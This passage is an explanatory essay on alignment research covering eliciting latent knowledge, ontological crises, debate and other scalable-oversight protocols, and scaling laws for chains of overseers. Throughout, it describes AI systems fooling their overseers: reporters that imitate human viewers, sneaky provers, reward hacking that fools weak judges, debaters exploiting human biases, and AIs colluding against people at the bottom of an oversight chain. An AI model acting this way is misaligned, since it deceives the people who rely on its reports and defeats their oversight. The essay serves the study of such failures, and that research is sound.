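More cameras would help against a clumsy trick, but people would then have to install sensors faster than the AI could find ways around them. Christiano and colleagues looked instead for a training method that would produce the direct translator. They proposed one method at a time and tried to imagine any situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail.

One method is to label cases using knowledge that an ordinary viewer lacks. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then says what really happened. The camera's software might have a hundred flaws that a person could discover. If the operator exploits flaw 9 and the viewers think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, a reporter that imitates the viewers will give the wrong answer, and training will correct it. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough person, who checks all hundred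 flaws, would pass and then fail later, when the AI exploited some fact about transistors that no person knew.

People could learn more physics with help from other AI systems. But training may find useful patterns with far less effort than science needs to explain them, so human knowledge might never catch up. People might even try to adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos. In the worst case, nothing in that model would correspond to a diamond, so they would be no closer to an answer.

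Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions, while a translator is more like a dictionary. If the AI's concepts are close to ours, the dictionary is short and the penalty favours the translator. But if the AI predicts everything from low-level physics, the dictionary entry for "a person in the room" could be enormous. Once the dictionary is more complicated than the model of a person, the penalty favours the simulator. So this approach works less well as the AI's concepts get stranger, which is when people would most need it.

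The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, has to give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant difference between the two.

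These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues thought the simplest training method might well produce an honest reporter, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on, but they didn't want to depend on that.

### When a goal outlives its concepts

The vault's reporter has to translate from the AI's concepts into ours. An AI that changes its own concepts faces a similar problem with its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine built to keep a room at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces its physics with a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything in its model of the world. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's new model leaves its old goal undefined in this way.

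De Blanc proposed matching each state in the new model with states in the old one, and then carrying the old values across:

value of a new state = sum of (probability that it matches an old state × value of that old state)

The procedure chooses the matching under which each model, after translation, best predicts what the other predicts. De Blanc tried it on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. After ten runs, the best matching was:

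| New square, from the left | Matches old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the fifth square matches the old right-hand end, so the agent goes there, as anyone would hope.

The matching preserves the old model's predictions as well as it can, but it can't account for the programmers' reason for choosing a goal, because that reason was never part of the model. Suppose the goal in the example had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares. That square is third from the left and second from the right, but in the longer corridor those are different places. The matching gives new square 4 a value of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, so the agent stands second from the right. If the programmers had chosen the old square because there was a door three squares from the left, the agent would be in the wrong place.

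De Blanc said the method was ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that every old concept has some counterpart. Conitzer mentions people who care what happens to ghosts, which poses a problem for an AI that knows there are no ghosts.

Christiano and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these problems by asking about causes instead of definitions. An AI might think only about constantly changing fields, with no lasting object that corresponds to a chair. People can still ask it why the chair looks the same as it did a minute ago. "Nothing has happened to it" is a good answer if it is an ordinary chair, and clearly a false one if somebody swapped it for a copy. The AI can answer correctly without deciding exactly what counts as a chair, but it still has to connect the fields to the question somehow.

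### Experiments and proposals since 2021

Researchers have since tested parts of this problem on language models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while keeping it secret. Several techniques helped auditors discover the secrets, some by questioning the model and others by examining its internal states. These results are encouraging for secrets that people could easily state. But the researchers had planted the secrets, so they knew when an auditor was right, whereas the vault's overseers would not.

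*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) avoids human labels. A model labels the examples itself, and the method searches for a set of labels that fit together well. On a task where models far outperform people, this brought out more of the model's ability than human labels did. The researchers also built a test that the method was bound to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing about good poetry would lead a model to that rule. The method finds whatever concept stands out to the model. In the vault, that might be "the diamond is there", but it might also be "a person would think the diamond is there", especially for a model that had learned from human writing.

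In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how easy its evaluator was to sway, and later told it that the evaluator could not be swayed. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing earned more points whenever s was above 1. The rate of false agreement was 47.9% without the descriptions of the evaluator and 21.6% with them, although in three of the nine training runs the model did not overcome its original habit of agreeing.

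The result shows that a model can sometimes behave well for a stricter evaluator than any in its training. But the model only had to extend a trend it had seen, in a subject where people know all the answers. In the vault example, it would have to work out how to behave for an evaluator who knew things no person knows. It might instead behave as it would for a very careful person, whom the photograph would still fool.

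The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mostly on predicting a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. If a model would cause a disaster on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than running them on random inputs. But this method works on average over networks with random parameters, and ARC doesn't yet know how to account for the structure that training adds.

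The same account discusses a tool that would address the vault more directly, by detecting when a result looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. The account also says that the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good is a real technical problem that ARC has spent little time on recently.

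Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals by then. Many of these methods rely on monitoring AI systems and preventing harmful actions. He says that even optimists about these methods typically expect them to fail at some point, when humans rely on advice they can't trust and can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

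## Can a weaker judge check a stronger reasoner step by step?

A judge who can't follow a machine's whole argument may still be able to settle one disputed step. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, and many try to break a large question into small ones the judge can answer. The best-studied is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and look for mistakes in each other's case, and a person decides who won. Developers reward the winner, hoping that training will favour the truth because lies are easier to attack.

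### Questioning someone who knows more

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 correct answers should convince the man that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference. He still wouldn't know that they differ in colour, since his friend might be detecting a faint smell.

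In an interactive proof, a weak verifier puts unpredictable questions to a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Researchers proved in 1990 that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in a class called PSPACE, as Russell and Sundaram (1993) recount in *The Revitalized Relationship Between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP, and PSpace*. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory but may need an astronomically long time, while the verifier can check the answers quickly.

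The 1990 proof turns the whole computation into algebra, which doesn't work if some steps require human judgement, such as whether a medical study has obvious flaws. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers new single-prover methods that allow such steps. It also objects that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of them truthful.

A second prover can greatly reduce the judge's work. The child at the chessboard had to check 27,000 lines of play to confirm a forced checkmate. If two perfect players disagreed about whether the checkmate was forced, the child could settle it by watching them play a single line, because a player with an escape would use it.

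### A million steps, twenty choices

Suppose Alice says that an account starting at zero holds £5 million after 2^20 entries (1,048,576), and Bob disagrees. A judge who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about four months, working day and night. Instead, Alice states the balance at the halfway point. If Bob disputes that balance, they look at the first half, and if he accepts it, they look at the second. They repeat this with the chosen half, halving the disputed stretch each time, until after 20 choices a single entry is left. Alice and Bob agree on the balance before that entry and disagree on the balance after it, so the judge only has to do one addition.

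Doubling the length of an argument adds only one choice to the debate, so debate is a promising way to check arguments that would be too long to read if fully unfolded. If each choice halved what was left, two debaters would need about 346 choices to reach a single term of the Mathlib entry that unfolds to 10^104 terms.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a version in which Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. If each step is a simple logical operation on two inputs, the number of bits the judge has to read is at most

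log₂(number of steps) + 3.

For 2^20 steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which step Bob means and three to check it. The paper also proves that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits. But it assumes the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always knows where the mistake is.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one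 range but can't say which. If he could identify a wrong range each time the ranges were split further, he could factor the number.

If one of 2^20 steps is false and neither debater knows which, Bob has to guess at each of the 20 choices. His chance of reaching the false step is (½)^20, or about one in a million. The judge does no better by picking a step at random. Nearly every step the judge checks will be correct, just as in an honest argument.

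This also happened in debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano could construct such an argument for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has enough false claims to support almost anything. Honest arguments could look similar, since they were also long and an error at any of many points could invalidate them.

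Bob can sometimes show that Alice is bluffing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that he multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product's factors. He already knows the factors, so he can catch her if she claims knowledge she doesn't have. But for some problems, nobody knows how to make up a test question that Bob can answer and Alice can't tell from a real one.

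### Estimates instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. She earns points in proportion to his error, but only if she gets the direction right.

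Suppose Alice has hidden one false part among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick inside that part, he is off by about 0.01, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

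probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a robust argument. The original paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

The three researchers who found the error have since designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers in a field support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. This corresponds to a ρ of 4. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive,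 and she then loses.

Now suppose the argument has three levels, with 99 items of evidence under each claim, so the bottom level has 99^3, or 970,299, items. If Alice keeps claiming two-thirds support, Bob's chance of following a lie all the way down is at least (¼)^3, or one in 64, and he would catch her with 99% probability if they repeated the debate about 300 times. The ledger has roughly as many steps, but both halves must be right at every level, so ρ is 2 at each of 20 levels and Bob's chance is again one in 2^20. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs without further assumptions about how people make judgements.

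These protocols therefore reject some correct arguments. Rejecting them seems sensible when each step depends on a rough human judgement, but it would exclude most long mathematical proofs, which a single false step can ruin. Lean can verify those proofs because it checks every step. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the earlier protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

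### Steps that are short only for the machine

Each of these debates has to end in a question that a person can answer, but a step that is simple in the machine's concepts might be enormous in ours. Barnes and Christiano compare this to an expert making an argument to a layperson. Her concepts allow a short argument, but she may trust them because of long experience, which she can't break into steps for the layperson to check.

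*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether debate could use the short argument as a guide to the long one. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,024 steps, and each expands into 1,024 steps people can judge, so the full human version has 2^20 steps. Alice could write out her short version, let Bob choose a step, and expand only that one, for a total of 2,048 steps. But Bob has to know which step to choose, and then where to look inside the expansion. An AI might recognize from its own concepts that a conclusion is wrong, but those concepts might not help it find the error in a translation it would never use itself. The obfuscated arguments problem then returns, and this seems to be the most serious obstacle to using debate on unfamiliar concepts.

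It is also unclear whether every machine step expands into steps people can judge. The same work relies on a widely held thesis that any computation can run on a standard computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. If that is right, the number of steps in the human version is at most some fixed power of the number in the machine's. With a power of three, a thousand machine steps could become up to a billion human ones.

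However, those steps might be only the network's own arithmetic, which shows what it computed but not whether the result is true. A judge could verify every multiplication by which the retinal network classified an eye as a man's and still need the patient's records to know if it was right. Barnes and Christiano similarly say that debate suits what a model knows through reasoning, while people would need other grounds for trusting what it has learned by generalising from data.

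If people can't form a concept at all, the judge can at best test its observable consequences, as the colour-blind man did. In the vault, for example, a debater who knew about the photograph could suggest moving the camera.

Debate offers a defence against a debater who keeps changing the meaning of an unfamiliar term. Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which has no access to what was said later. If the copy and the debater use the term differently, the judge can see the contradiction without understanding the term.

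### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a much larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. They then trained a new verifier on the prover's latest attempts and repeated the process.

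Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, and people judged them less reliably. After the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as before any training, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

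The method worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Better settings might have fixed either problem. Training both models also required knowing the right answers.

Everyone in the experiment already had the concepts of school maths, so the loss in performance came mainly from having to write clearly. The loss could be much larger for an AI with more productive concepts than its verifier, because training would reward it for arguments that avoid those concepts. The AI might then give up the advantage that made it useful.

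### How well judges do

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Across five experiments, 507 people judged the debates, choosing between two statements before and after reading one. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI, which might be arguing for either answer, left it at about 49%. When the researchers combined judges' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but even after a debate, individual judges were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

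Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

People can also side with a debater for bad reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on debates in which one debater exploited a common bias. Of the judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, 119 out of 188 chose that debater. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to a bias, and the judges who wrote them chose that debater about as often as the rest did. Judges who did look for inconsistencies chose that debater in only two of eight cases. This is encouraging, but eight cases are far too few to rely on.

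Having several people judge each question reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes that nearly everyone makes. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, treats these shared mistakes as a weakness of debate. A debater trained to win could learn to steer towards questions that people reliably get wrong. The institute's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. Even with these, the sketch presents debate as good enough only where the stakes are low.

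*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps an AI judge mark a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic. Longer debates added little to the benefit of a single critique.

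A judge can't check a criticism that depends on a concept it lacks, so it would have to take the criticism on trust. Two AIs might make the judge's task easier by working through their disagreement together, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). For one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. However, two cooperating AIs could agree on something false, with no opposing AI to point out the error to the judge.

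In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on competition-style maths, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training continued.

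This worked only when the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can prevent a critic from explaining itself properly. A critic would have trouble teaching a judge a new concept in 150 words.

### A chain of overseers

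If the gap between people and the most capable AI is too large for one debate, people could put other AIs in between. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described an early proposal called iterated amplification. A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does larger tasks by giving parts to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. Repeating this produces increasingly capable models, each trained with help from the last.

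Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how likely such a chain is to hold. They rate overseers and the AIs trying to evade them on a scale like that of chess ratings:

probability that one link holds = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's skill at overseeing and H is the AI's skill at evading. Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. In one version of their model, both skills rise in step with general ability. The table applies this to an invented case, where the final AI is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer and the links divide the gap equally.

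| Links | Overseer beats an equally capable AI 99% of the time | Overseer beats an equally capable AI 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.01% |

Adding links to the chain helps a great deal when overseeing is much easier than evading oversight, but it makes failure even more likely when the two are equally hard.

Engels and colleagues also had AI models play four games that imitate oversight. At a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of links, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape. A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in debate, so the result there is close to chance. A better reason for optimism about debate is that more capable models were better judges but not much more persuasive debaters. The researchers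 used models from 2025 and earlier and told them to misbehave, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

Multiplying the probabilities also treats the links as independent. If each AI learns from the one before, the AIs may share a blind spot, and an argument that fools one could fool them all. They might also cooperate against the people at the bottom of the chain.

A chain could also fail through honest mistakes in translation. Suppose people tell the first AI to reject any plan that harms someone. To judge a more capable AI, each overseer has to apply "harm" to possibilities that the one below it never considered, much as the Flatlanders had to decide whether their forbidden rectangle extended upward. Each extension might seem reasonable to the AI below, but the last AI's idea of harm could still end up far from what people meant. People would still get an answer in familiar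 words, such as "nobody will be harmed". Adding links makes each translation easier but gives the meaning more chances to drift.
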